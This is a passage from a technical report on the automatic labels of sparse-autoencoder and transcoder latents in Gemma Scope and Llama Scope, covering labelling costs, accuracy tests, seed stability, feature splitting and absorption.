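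GPT-4o mini also wrote labels for Llama Scope. On Neuronpedia, its label for one latent at layer 17 is "sentences that explain the purpose of a document". At a user's request, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a second label of about 30 words, which adds that these sentences often come before educational content or between sections of a technical document.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled latents in a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder at layer 5 of the 27B chat model. Neuronpedia lists the labels under *np_acts-logits-general*, and they include "browser developer tools", "legal representation" and "polishing writing".

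Both of Neuronpedia's newer methods show the explainer 24 tokens around the latent's strongest activations. The labels most users see are therefore likely to describe the strongest examples, and could miss things the latent responds to more weakly. The labels by Paulo and colleagues draw on a wider range of activation strengths.

The text sample also differs between suites. Neuronpedia's entry for latent 11,515 uses 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. For one Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, Neuronpedia used 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens from two chat datasets, or about 122 million tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire about five times in the smaller sample and about 120 times in the larger one, provided it was equally common in conversations.

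A Neuronpedia user can type a concept and get the latents whose labels are closest to it in meaning, or enter a passage and get the latents that activate most strongly on it. In a single dictionary, Neuronpedia can also list the top latents for each token, with a threshold to filter out latents that fire often.

An auditor looking for latents for deception should search both by label and by passage. Searching by label is quick, but it can't find a latent that has no label and may miss one with a poor label. Searching by passage doesn't depend on labels, but the auditor has to think of text that activates the latent.

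### Whether every latent has a label

Not every latent has a label, and the gap is largest in Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind's demonstration for the suite originally gave 26 January 2026 as the expected date for finishing the labels. Two days after that date, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that some models were still unfinished and moved the date to 14 February.

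Finishing that work wouldn't have covered the whole suite. Chanin and colleagues count more than 64 million latents that users can browse on Neuronpedia, across all ten Gemma 3 models. The all-layer sets contain 7,520 dictionaries, half of them 16K wide and half 262K wide:

3,760 × (16,384 + 262,144) ≈ 1.05 billion

Even if every latent on Neuronpedia had a label, the labeled latents would make up only about 6% of that number. Some have no label. In 2026, for example, the site's entry for latent 260,426 of a layer-10 transcoder for the 4B chat model read "No Explanations Found".

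A nonempty label field doesn't always contain a usable label. For one latent in the 27B chat model, Neuronpedia stored a long passage of Gemini's unfinished reasoning about what the label should be. For another, it stored only the letter "M". A count of nonempty labels would include both.

The labels that Paulo and colleagues released also cover only part of the first Gemma Scope. For Gemma 2 9B, they labelled the narrow and wide residual-stream dictionaries and the narrow MLP ones. Across all 42 layers, these contain about 6.9 million latents, or 37% of the 18.6 million in the model's sets that cover every layer, counting one sparsity setting for each dictionary. Some of these latents never fired in the text sample, so the number with usable labels is probably lower. Neuronpedia has labels for other dictionaries, including those for Gemma 2 2B.

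Versions of a dictionary with different sparsity settings also need separate labels, because latent 11,515 in the version with an L0 of 72 has no particular connection to latent 11,515 in another version.

Whether every Llama Scope latent has a label is unconfirmed. Paulo and colleagues also labelled Llama 3.1 8B latents, but those came from EleutherAI's own 262K-wide dictionaries, not Llama Scope.

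### What the labels cost

EleutherAI's 2024 pipeline used about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per label. For the 1,277,952 latents in the narrowest complete set for Gemma 2 2B, this comes to about 1.23 billion input tokens and 38 million output tokens. If a and b are the prices in dollars per million input and output tokens, then

cost ≈ 1,231a + 38b

At assumed prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, labeling the whole set would cost about $138. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated $160 per million labels with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about $204 and $4,345 for this set. Paulo and colleagues give $200 per million labels, or about $256 for the set. Their prompt includes 40 passages totaling 1,280 tokens before any instructions, so the $138 estimate, which assumes 963 input tokens per label, is too low for it. With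 2,000 input tokens per label, the cost at the assumed prices would be about $271.

Scoring the labels costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of testing each label on 100 passages, mostly with a 70B Llama model as the judge. The table applies their prices to the same 1,277,952 latents.

| Test | Input tokens per latent | Cost for the set |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (with a small encoder) | 4,000 | $640 |
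| Detection | 17,000 | $7,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $8,600 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | 104,900 | $46,000 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $239,000 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the judge's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which companies with closed models generally don't provide. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, researchers would have to simulate one token at a time, which would cost about $2.8 million.

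At the rates published by Paulo and colleagues, labeling all 1.05 billion latents in the all-layer sets of Gemma Scope 2 would cost about $210,000, and testing the labels with detection alone would add about $6 million.

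## How accurate the labels are

The developers of all three suites tested samples of their latents, mostly checking whether each latent follows a pattern that a person or a model could describe. A latent with a clear pattern can still have the wrong label on Neuronpedia, so the share of correct labels is probably lower than the share of describable latents.

### The suites' own tests

The Llama Scope paper reports on a sample of 768 latents, 128 from each of six narrow residual-stream dictionaries at layers 7, 15 and 23. Three of the dictionaries, with 384 of the latents, belong to the Llama Scope suite, and the other three are the older ReLU type. GPT-4o read the 20 passages that activated each latent most strongly, wrote a description, and graded the pattern from 1 (none) to 5 (clear, with no exceptions). The two types of dictionary scored about the same. The researchers also checked some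 of the latents by hand and found that about 10% were uninterpretable.

This doesn't mean that 90% of the labels were accurate, because a latent with a grade of 2 has only a broad theme, and a grade of 3 allows quite a few exceptions. GPT-4o graded each latent on the same passages it had used to write the description, and it saw none of the weaker activations, a limitation that He and colleagues acknowledge. The test also left out the wide dictionaries and the other three sites.

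In the Gemma Scope paper, Lieberum and colleagues reproduce a human study that Rajamanoharan and colleagues carried out on 81 dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. Five people each rated one latent from every dictionary, giving 405 ratings. They saw passages from the whole range of activation strengths and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the latent mostly had a single meaning. JumpReLU, TopK and Gated dictionaries received similar ratings. Only 135 of the ratings were for JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope. If half of those answers were "yes", the margin of error would be about ±8 percentage points. With just 15 of these ratings for each combination of layer and site, the study is too small to show where in the model the latents are easiest to interpret.

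Rajamanoharan and colleagues also had Gemini Flash label 1,000 latents in each of 154 dictionaries, then simulate the latents' activations from the labels. They used the same passages for both steps but withheld the true activations during the second. A label can fit the examples it came from and fail on new text, so the correlations between the simulated and true activations are probably higher than they would be on unseen passages.

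To test the labels in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind gave a language model a latent's label and a mixed list of passages and asked which passages activate the latent. The test covered residual-stream latents at four layers of Gemma 3 1B. Scores were slightly lower for latents that fire often than for those that fire rarely.

Poor labels on frequent latents matter more for reading a particular text than for browsing a dictionary, because frequent latents make up a large share of those active on a typical token. Suppose 164 of a dictionary's 32,768 latents are each active on 10% of tokens, and L0 is 50. They are only 0.5% of the dictionary, but they account for 16.4 of the 50 latents active on an average token, or about a third. Poor labels on these 164 would barely lower the average score over all latents.

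### Scores on new passages

Paulo and colleagues tested labels on passages that hadn't been used to write them. For the 131K-wide residual-stream dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 9B, they used Llama 3.1 70B both to write the labels and to judge them. They tested more than 500 latents, each on 100 passages that activated it and 100 that didn't. The median score was 76% on fuzzing (picking out the right tokens) and 74% on detection (picking out the right passages). Labels assigned at random scored 51% on both. A quarter of the real labels scored 63% or less on detection.

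Scores were lower in the first few layers and stayed about the same through the rest of the model. Residual-stream latents scored slightly higher than MLP-output latents, and wider dictionaries scored higher than narrower ones. Google DeepMind, by contrast, found that width had little effect on the scores for Gemma 3 1B. The two teams used different models and pipelines, so each result could be right for its own dictionaries.

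We can probably learn little from these averages about the rarest latents. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire only about ten times in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, which is too few to collect 100 activating passages. This affects wide dictionaries most. About 10% of latents in the 16K-wide dictionaries fired no more than 200 times in the sample, and the share was about three times as high in the 131K-wide ones.

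Labels written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than those written by Llama 3.1 70B, and both scored about as well as labels written by a person. Paulo and colleagues developed their prompt for Llama, so Claude might have done better with a different one. Still, the result suggests that many low scores come from the latents themselves, or from the choice of example passages, rather than from a weak explainer.

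The score also depends on the test and on the judge. Simulation scores were higher on average with Claude as the judge than with Llama. Fuzzing and simulation ranked 800 labels similarly, with a correlation of 0.75, but surprisal and simulation had a correlation of only 0.15. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fit a total of 700 passages. The human ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, but only 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding scores.

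*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) is subtitled "Pipeline Choices Dominate Autointerpretability Score Variance". If that holds for these suites, and one dictionary's labels score 80% in one pipeline while another's score 75% in a different pipeline, the gap is no reason to prefer the first dictionary.

A comparison within one pipeline is more informative than one across pipelines. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* compares SAEs on MLP outputs with skip transcoders for the same MLPs. All the dictionaries in the table have 131,072 latents, of which 32 are active on each token. The fuzzing and detection scores are averages over 500 latents, and the simulation scores over 50, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

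| Model | Dictionary | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 77.2% | 71.7% | 0.34 |
| | Skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 0.35 |
| | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.44 |

The skip transcoders did better on every test. Their labels also stayed accurate at weaker activations, which the paper takes as a sign that each latent is closer to having a single meaning. Another possible reason is that a transcoder latent responds to the MLP's input, which may be easier to describe in terms of the text than the MLP's output. The researchers trained these dictionaries themselves, so the exact scores don't apply to the transcoders in Gemma Scope or Llama Scope.

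### Too narrow and too broad

Two labels can have the same percentage of correct answers even though one is too narrow and the other too broad. Recall, the share of a latent's activating passages that match the label, is low when the label is too narrow. Precision, the share of matching passages that activate the latent, is low when the label is too broad.

Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 passages out of a million, and nearly all of those 1,000 are about railway bridges. The table compares three possible labels. The last column gives each label's score on a test with equal numbers of activating and randomly chosen inactive passages, assuming the judge applies the label perfectly.

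| Label | Matching passages | Of these, activating | Precision | Recall | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge | 200 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| Railway bridges | 1,100 | 900 | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| Bridges | 10,000 | 950 | 9.5% | 95% | 97% |

The broadest label gets the highest score, although more than 90% of the passages that match it don't activate the latent. Half of the test passages activate the latent, compared with one in 1,000 in ordinary text, and fewer than 1% of the inactive test passages mention a bridge. The judge therefore has almost no chance to mistake a passage that only mentions a bridge for one that activates the latent.

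Paulo and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest taking the inactive passages from latents with similar directions, which would make a label easier to falsify. If all the inactive passages in the example were about road bridges, the label "bridges" would match them all and its score would fall to 47.5%, while "railway bridges" could still score around 95%. Paulo and colleagues also cite work by EleutherAI and Goodfire in which a significant fraction of labels couldn't distinguish between similar latents. Scores from tests with random inactive passages are therefore likely to overstate how specific the labels are.

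Both faults occur in labels for real latents. The "buffer" latent in Gemma 2 9B also responds to "buffs" and "Buffy", so the label based on its strongest examples was too narrow. That label scored 80% on fuzzing and 74% on detection, compared with 95% and 93% for the label based on the whole range. For the latent about food and leftovers, the label based on the whole range was the vague one about prepositions and articles. It scored 57% on fuzzing and 54% on detection, while the label based on the strongest examples scored 89% on both.

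On average, labels based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive passages, but their accuracy fell faster as the activations got weaker. The meaning such a label gives may therefore apply only to strong activations, and using it to interpret a weak one could be a mistake. This risk applies to Neuronpedia's newer labels, which are written from the strongest examples.

A high score on a single test can be misleading too. The label for one latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 90% on fuzzing but only 43% on detection. The judge could tell which marked words fit the label, but the label described the context so vaguely that many passages that didn't activate the latent also seemed to fit.

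### What triggers a latent and what it does

All the scores so far measure how well a label predicts when a latent fires. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, also tested whether labels describe how latents affect the model's output. They sampled 40 latents from each dictionary they used, 4,160 in total from Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 2,560 from Llama Scope. They took the usual kind of label, based on activating passages, from Neuronpedia, so those results apply directly to labels people use.

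In their input test, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro only the label and had it write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. They then ran the model containing the latent on all ten and recorded the latent's highest activation in each sentence. The label passed if the average was higher for the first five. It failed if the latent stayed inactive on all ten.

This test can show that a label is wrong, because it checks the label against newly generated text. But it is lenient, since any difference in the right direction is enough to pass. The label "bridges" would probably pass for the railway-bridge latent if even one of the five sentences happened to mention a train.

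In the output test, the model continued prompts such as "I think" with the labeled latent set to a high strength, then did the same with each of two randomly chosen latents. GPT-4o mini judged which of the three sets of text matched the label. A random guess would be right 33% of the time.

They compared Neuronpedia's labels with two kinds based on a latent's effects. One kind uses the tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes or suppresses, and the other uses the tokens whose scores change most when the researcher amplifies the latent. The table gives the output-test results for residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B. Its last column estimates how often the judge recognised the latent's effect, assuming that it guessed at random otherwise.

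| Evidence behind the label | Correct choices | Effect recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 49.2% | 24% |
| Tokens promoted by the decoder direction | 56.5% | 35% |
| Tokens affected by amplification | 54.9% | 32% |

Labels based on effects did better, but none of the three kinds did well. Inaccurate labels may not be the only reason, since some latents may have no effect that is easy to describe, and amplifying a latent may have made some of the text hard to judge.

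Neuronpedia's labels did better on the input test than both kinds of effect-based label. Labels did well on both tests when the explainer was given activating passages and either kind of token list. For the same set of Gemma latents, these labels passed the input test, which is lenient, about 67% of the time, compared with 53% for labels written from the two token lists alone.

One of their examples shows why a label may need to describe both the text that activates a latent and the tokens the latent promotes. The latent fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. This suggests that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the activating passages would miss the effect on the model's output, and one based only on the promoted tokens could suggest that the latent responds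 to military history.

Paulo and colleagues found a similar mismatch at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, meaning their effects were easier to describe. For instance, the latent that makes the model write about reputation scored only 60% on detection. So some latents that look uninterpretable in the usual tests may have a clear effect on the model's output.

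Effect-based labels can also describe latents that never fired in the text sample, because the explainer can write them without any activating passages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used such labels to find inputs that activate Gemma Scope latents previously thought to be dead. These labels could fill some of the gaps on Neuronpedia.

The kind of label to search depends on the purpose. A label that describes what activates a latent is useful for detecting text about fraud, but stopping a model from writing fraudulent emails requires knowing how the latent affects the model's output.

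### Searching a million labels for one concept

Suppose a suite has a million labelled latents, of which 20 represent deception. Let r be the share of those 20 whose labels mention deception, and f the share of all the other latents whose labels mention it by mistake. A search of the labels should then give

expected misses = 20 × (1 − r)

expected false hits = 999,980 × f

If r is 0.75, the search finds 15 of the 20 latents and misses 5. The number of false hits depends on f.

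| Wrong labels that mention deception | Expected false hits | Share of hits that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 60% |

Even if only one irrelevant latent in 1,000 has a label that matches the search, more than 98% of the results will be wrong, because irrelevant latents far outnumber relevant ones.

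The values of r and f here are assumptions and can't be derived from the published scores. A detection score measures how well a label sorts passages, whereas f is how often a label mentions deception by mistake. A label can be wrong without mentioning deception. If 30% of the labels were wrong and spread evenly over 10,000 topics, each topic would get only 30 false hits. Deception would probably get more than its share, since an explainer could easily mislabel fraud, fiction, magic tricks or honest mistakes as deception.

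False hits mostly waste time. At one minute each, checking 1,000 of them would take about 17 hours. A researcher could shorten the list by running the model on new passages about deception and about similar topics, then keeping only the latents that respond to the deception passages. If this check kept 90% of the 15 correct hits and 2% of the 1,000 false ones, about 14 correct hits and 20 false ones would remain.

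Misses are harder to deal with because the search results don't show them. Suppose only one latent represents the concept. About 85% of the latents in the 131K-wide dictionaries fired at least once in the sample that Paulo and colleagues used, so at most 85% could have labels based on activating passages. If the label mentions the right concept 75% of the time, the chance of finding the latent is about 64%. The chance would be lower for a rare concept, since its latent is less likely to fire in the sample.

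An auditor who starts out thinking it equally likely that such a latent does or doesn't exist should still give it a 27% chance after finding nothing. If three latents represented the concept, and the search had an independent 64% chance of finding each one, it would miss all three only about 5% of the time. In practice the misses probably aren't independent, because the same explainer labels all three latents from the same text sample and can miss the concept in all of them if that sample contains no passages about it.

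## Tests with other seeds, other widths and random models

Even a correct label describes a latent from one training run. Training starts from random directions, so a second run with a different random seed may produce a different dictionary that reconstructs the activations just as well. A latent that appears in only one of the two dictionaries may reflect chance in that run more than a feature of the model. Researchers check for this by retraining dictionaries with one thing changed, such as the seed, the amount of data or the width. They also apply the method to random models, or randomise part of the dictionary, to see which of the usual tests still give good results.

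### Two runs on the same data

The seed is the number that fixes the random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across runs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

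Suppose latent A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1, its closest match, leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.2. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so the algorithm selects that pairing.

A latent counted as shared if separate matchings on the encoder rows and the decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Random directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so 0.7 is far above chance, but it still allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

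Two dictionaries with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP in the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Llama Scope's wide dictionaries also have 131,072 latents and were trained on a closely related model, so a second training run could easily produce mostly different latents.

Adding more runs only slowly reduces the share of latents without a match. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. That is about 11,500 latents per dictionary and roughly 103,000 across all nine, three times the width of a single dictionary.

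Many of these unmatched latents look meaningful. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations". The label scored 0.865 on detection, but the latent's similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. Latents that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but a latent with a good label may not recur.

Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as dictionaries became wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. The widest dictionaries in a suite are the most attractive inventories because they have the most entries, but those entries probably also depend most on the seed.

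### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs, well above the Pythia figure, perhaps partly because the dictionaries were narrower and the encoders were not compared.

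They also compared activation functions at the same width.

| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The older ReLU dictionaries are the most stable but reconstruct less well. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK. At equal explained variance, JumpReLU is more stable than TopK. The Gemma suites use JumpReLU, while Llama Scope used TopK during training, so if this also holds for larger models, the Gemma dictionaries should depend less on their seeds than the Llama ones.

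Among the TopK dictionaries, stability fell as the number of active latents rose. This conflicts with the advice of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who argued that many published dictionaries have too few active latents and therefore blend correlated features. Both results could be right, because runs can agree on an incorrect dictionary. If blending two features lowers the loss, training will tend to blend them in every run, and the blend will look stable. A latent that recurs therefore still needs other evidence before it is included in an inventory, although one that doesn't recur is a poor candidate.

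The unstable latents in GPT-2 fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The unstable latents' labels mentioned substrings more often (39% against 11%) and phrases less often (4% against 32%). Gerasimov and colleagues also switched off sets of latents. Switching off unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than switching off stable ones, even with four times as many switched off. The damage was averaged over all tokens, so a few unstable latents could still matter a great deal on rare inputs.

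Some instability may arise because different dictionaries can fit the same data equally well. Suppose activations fill a plane evenly in every direction. Three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct any point in the plane, and so can three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest pairs across the two dictionaries have a similarity of only 0.5, so none of the latents recurs under the 0.7 rule.

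Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 had a recurrence rate of only about 25%, while the other 80 recurred in nearly every run. In GPT-2, the unstable latents together occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and they covered a similar space from run to run. An inventory could list such a space as one entry instead of choosing arbitrary directions within it. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

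Between 10 million and 10 billion training tokens, the unstable share fell but then levelled off at about 8%.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Most released dictionaries come from one run, and retraining them is expensive. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which latents would recur in others. They trained dictionaries with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds. The share of latents that recurred in both other runs was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. The last figure was so low partly because most latents in those dictionaries hardly ever fired.

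For the dictionaries with 64 active latents, a classifier using six statistics from one run ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. Firing frequency alone gave 61%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Crowding, the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, was the best single statistic at 82%. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur.

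The researchers had expected the opposite. One possible reason for the result is that crowded regions correspond to important concepts, which every run covers with several latents. If so, the most stable latents might also overlap most. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated similar decoder directions as a sign of blending, but their measure averages over all pairs of latents instead of the ten nearest, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

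Lim and colleagues also compared the activations of matched latents on the same text. The median correlation was 0.90, versus at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The 0.7 rule therefore seems to pair latents that respond to the same thing, at least in this small model.

The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. It scored 77% on GPT-2, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model. Applying it to Gemma Scope would require a further check, because the researchers developed it for TopK dictionaries.

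### Less data with the same setup

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same strict definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose.

| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
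|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

(BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per token.)

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary, but more than 80% of the BatchTopK latents were still different. A good reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that a dictionary's set of latents has stabilized.

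In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. This suggests the runs started from the same random directions. If so, fully independent runs might share even fewer latents. Gemma Scope's dictionaries were trained on at least eight times as much data as the largest dictionary in this study, so they should be closer to convergence.

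### Seeds in the Gemma suites

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Dictionaries of equal size that start with the same directions may end with similar latents partly for that reason, so a match between layers 12 and 13 doesn't show that two independent runs found the same feature. Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably affected a 2024 study by Balagansky and colleagues, which matched Gemma Scope latents in adjacent layers.

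Google DeepMind released extra seeds for Gemma Scope 2, so researchers can compare stability between dictionary types and model sizes, but only at one combination of width and L0 for each type. They would have to train more SAEs to find out whether the 1M-wide ones are less stable than the 16K ones. They could also use the extra seeds as examples to fit a stability classifier for JumpReLU, then use it to give every other latent in the suite a rough stability score.

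### Making the latents more stable

The simplest remedy is to use several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from their GPT-2 dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and did about as well on a standard set of benchmarks. Some of its latents became less stable during this training, which suggests less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

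Selecting only latents that recur across runs gives a more reliable list, though perhaps a less complete one. If a rare feature gets a latent in only one run out of twenty, this selection will discard it. An auditor looking for rare features would do better to search the whole pool of latents and use recurrence as a measure of confidence.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) changes the training so that *a*, the dot product of a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction, is fixed at 1 for every latent. If an activation is exactly twice the decoder direction, the encoder's score, ignoring its constant term, is 2*a*, which is the right strength only when *a* is 1. In ordinary dictionaries, *a* is near zero for many latents, and these latents tend to have poorer labels and no close counterpart in other runs.

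For SAEs with 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this method made the decoder directions of two runs more similar throughout training and nearly eliminated dead latents. Having fewer dead latents may explain some of the improvement, because a dead latent probably stays near its random starting direction and matches nothing in another run. The dictionaries were trained on only 50 million tokens, so the gain could be smaller at the scale of the suites.

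Claims of stability need checking for shared starting points. Archetypal SAEs, an earlier design that ties each direction to examples from the data, appeared very stable. In a separate study, Brzozowski and Chung report that this stability came from starting every run with the same data clusters, not from the design.

### Wider dictionaries and canonical units

Changing a dictionary's width can add new concepts or divide existing ones. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. Llama Scope's Brexit latent may have split off from a general latent for historical movements.

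An example shows why training favors splitting. Suppose a model represents three movements, each as a general direction g plus its own specific direction. All four directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and each text mentions one movement.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active at once | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average latent | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One latent per movement | 3 | 1 | 0 |
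| One for g and three specific | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The dictionary with one latent per movement is perfect by both usual measures, error and sparsity, but it has no latent for what the movements have in common. Adding a fourth latent, for g, would only increase the number of active latents.

The example also shows why counts of "new" latents depend on the matching rule. The average latent has a similarity of 0.82 with each of the three that replace it. If several latents can share one match, all three would count as already present in the narrow dictionary, whereas two would count as new if matches must be one-to-one.

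An inventory would ideally consist of canonical units, meaning entries that every good dictionary finds and that can't be divided further. Leask and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that dictionaries don't meet this ideal. As Gerasimov and colleagues summarise it, the study showed that latents vary with dictionary size and can be merged across dictionaries. It also broke latents down into smaller parts using a "meta SAE", a second dictionary fitted to the directions of the first. In the example above, a meta SAE could recover g and the three specific directions from the three combined latents.

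There may therefore be no correct width. A short list of general concepts and a long list of specific ones can both describe the same activations. This is harmless for someone who wants to find text about Brexit, but it is a problem for a claim such as "this model has 16,384 features at layer 12", because the number comes from the researcher's settings.

Paulo and Belrose draw a similar conclusion from tests with different seeds. They recommend treating feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activations into categories, which researchers can divide further, rather than as a search for the one true list of the model's features.

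### A latent with hidden exceptions

Splitting can also damage a general latent without removing it. This is called feature absorption, and Matryoshka training is meant to prevent it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and studied it using the first letters of words. If a latent for "lion" absorbs the information about the word's first letter, the latent for words that start with L fires on those words except "lion".

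Ordinary label tests would rarely detect this failure. If 1,000 words in a sample start with L and 50 of them are "lion", the latent fires on the other 950, and every passage that activates it fits the label. The passages where it fails are among those that don't activate it, and a random selection of those will rarely include the word "lion". If a researcher switched the latent off to remove information about the letter L, that information would also remain in place for "lion".

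The same thing could happen with a latent for deception. If a more specific latent, such as one for insurance fraud, had absorbed part of it, the general latent would not activate on insurance fraud, and a monitor that used only the general latent would miss those cases.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, describe Matryoshka training as notable progress against absorption. They measured how much absorption remains, using a score where 100 means none. They trained Matryoshka dictionaries with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For another version, they replaced 30% of the words or word pieces in the text, chosen at random, with a string of dots before running the model on it.

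| L0 | Matryoshka | Matryoshka with masking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Absorption was clearly worst in the sparsest dictionaries. Half of the all-layer dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have a target L0 of about 10, lower than any in the table, and all of them are much wider. Paulo and Belrose cite benchmark results in which absorption also increased with width and longer training. Researchers who want to rely on a general latent would therefore do better to take it from a narrower dictionary with a higher L0.

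Masking helped at low L0 but made little difference or slightly worsened the scores at high L0. Narayanaswamy and colleagues designed masking to break up features that often occur together. It isn't obvious why this should help with "lion", since the word and its first letter always occur on the same token. The published scores have no error ranges, so the smaller differences may be noise.

More training data may not reduce absorption either, though it can make latents more reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on at most 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

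### Dictionaries for random models

A random control shows what result a test gives when there is nothing to find. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text, and still obtained latents with plausible automatic labels. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

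A random model still assigns every token its own vector, so the text affects its activations. A latent that fires on "lion" can have a perfect label even if the model has learned nothing about lions. The result doesn't show that labels for trained models are wrong, but a high label score can come from patterns in the text without the model having learned a concept.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-2, using the same architecture and SAE settings for the trained model and a random one. Latents for the random model could again get high detection scores. But across a wide range of similarity thresholds, the share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable. Retraining with another seed therefore revealed a failure that automatic labels did not show.

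### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the dictionary instead. They used three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the directions stay at random values, and training adjusts the encoder.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's matrix stays random, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
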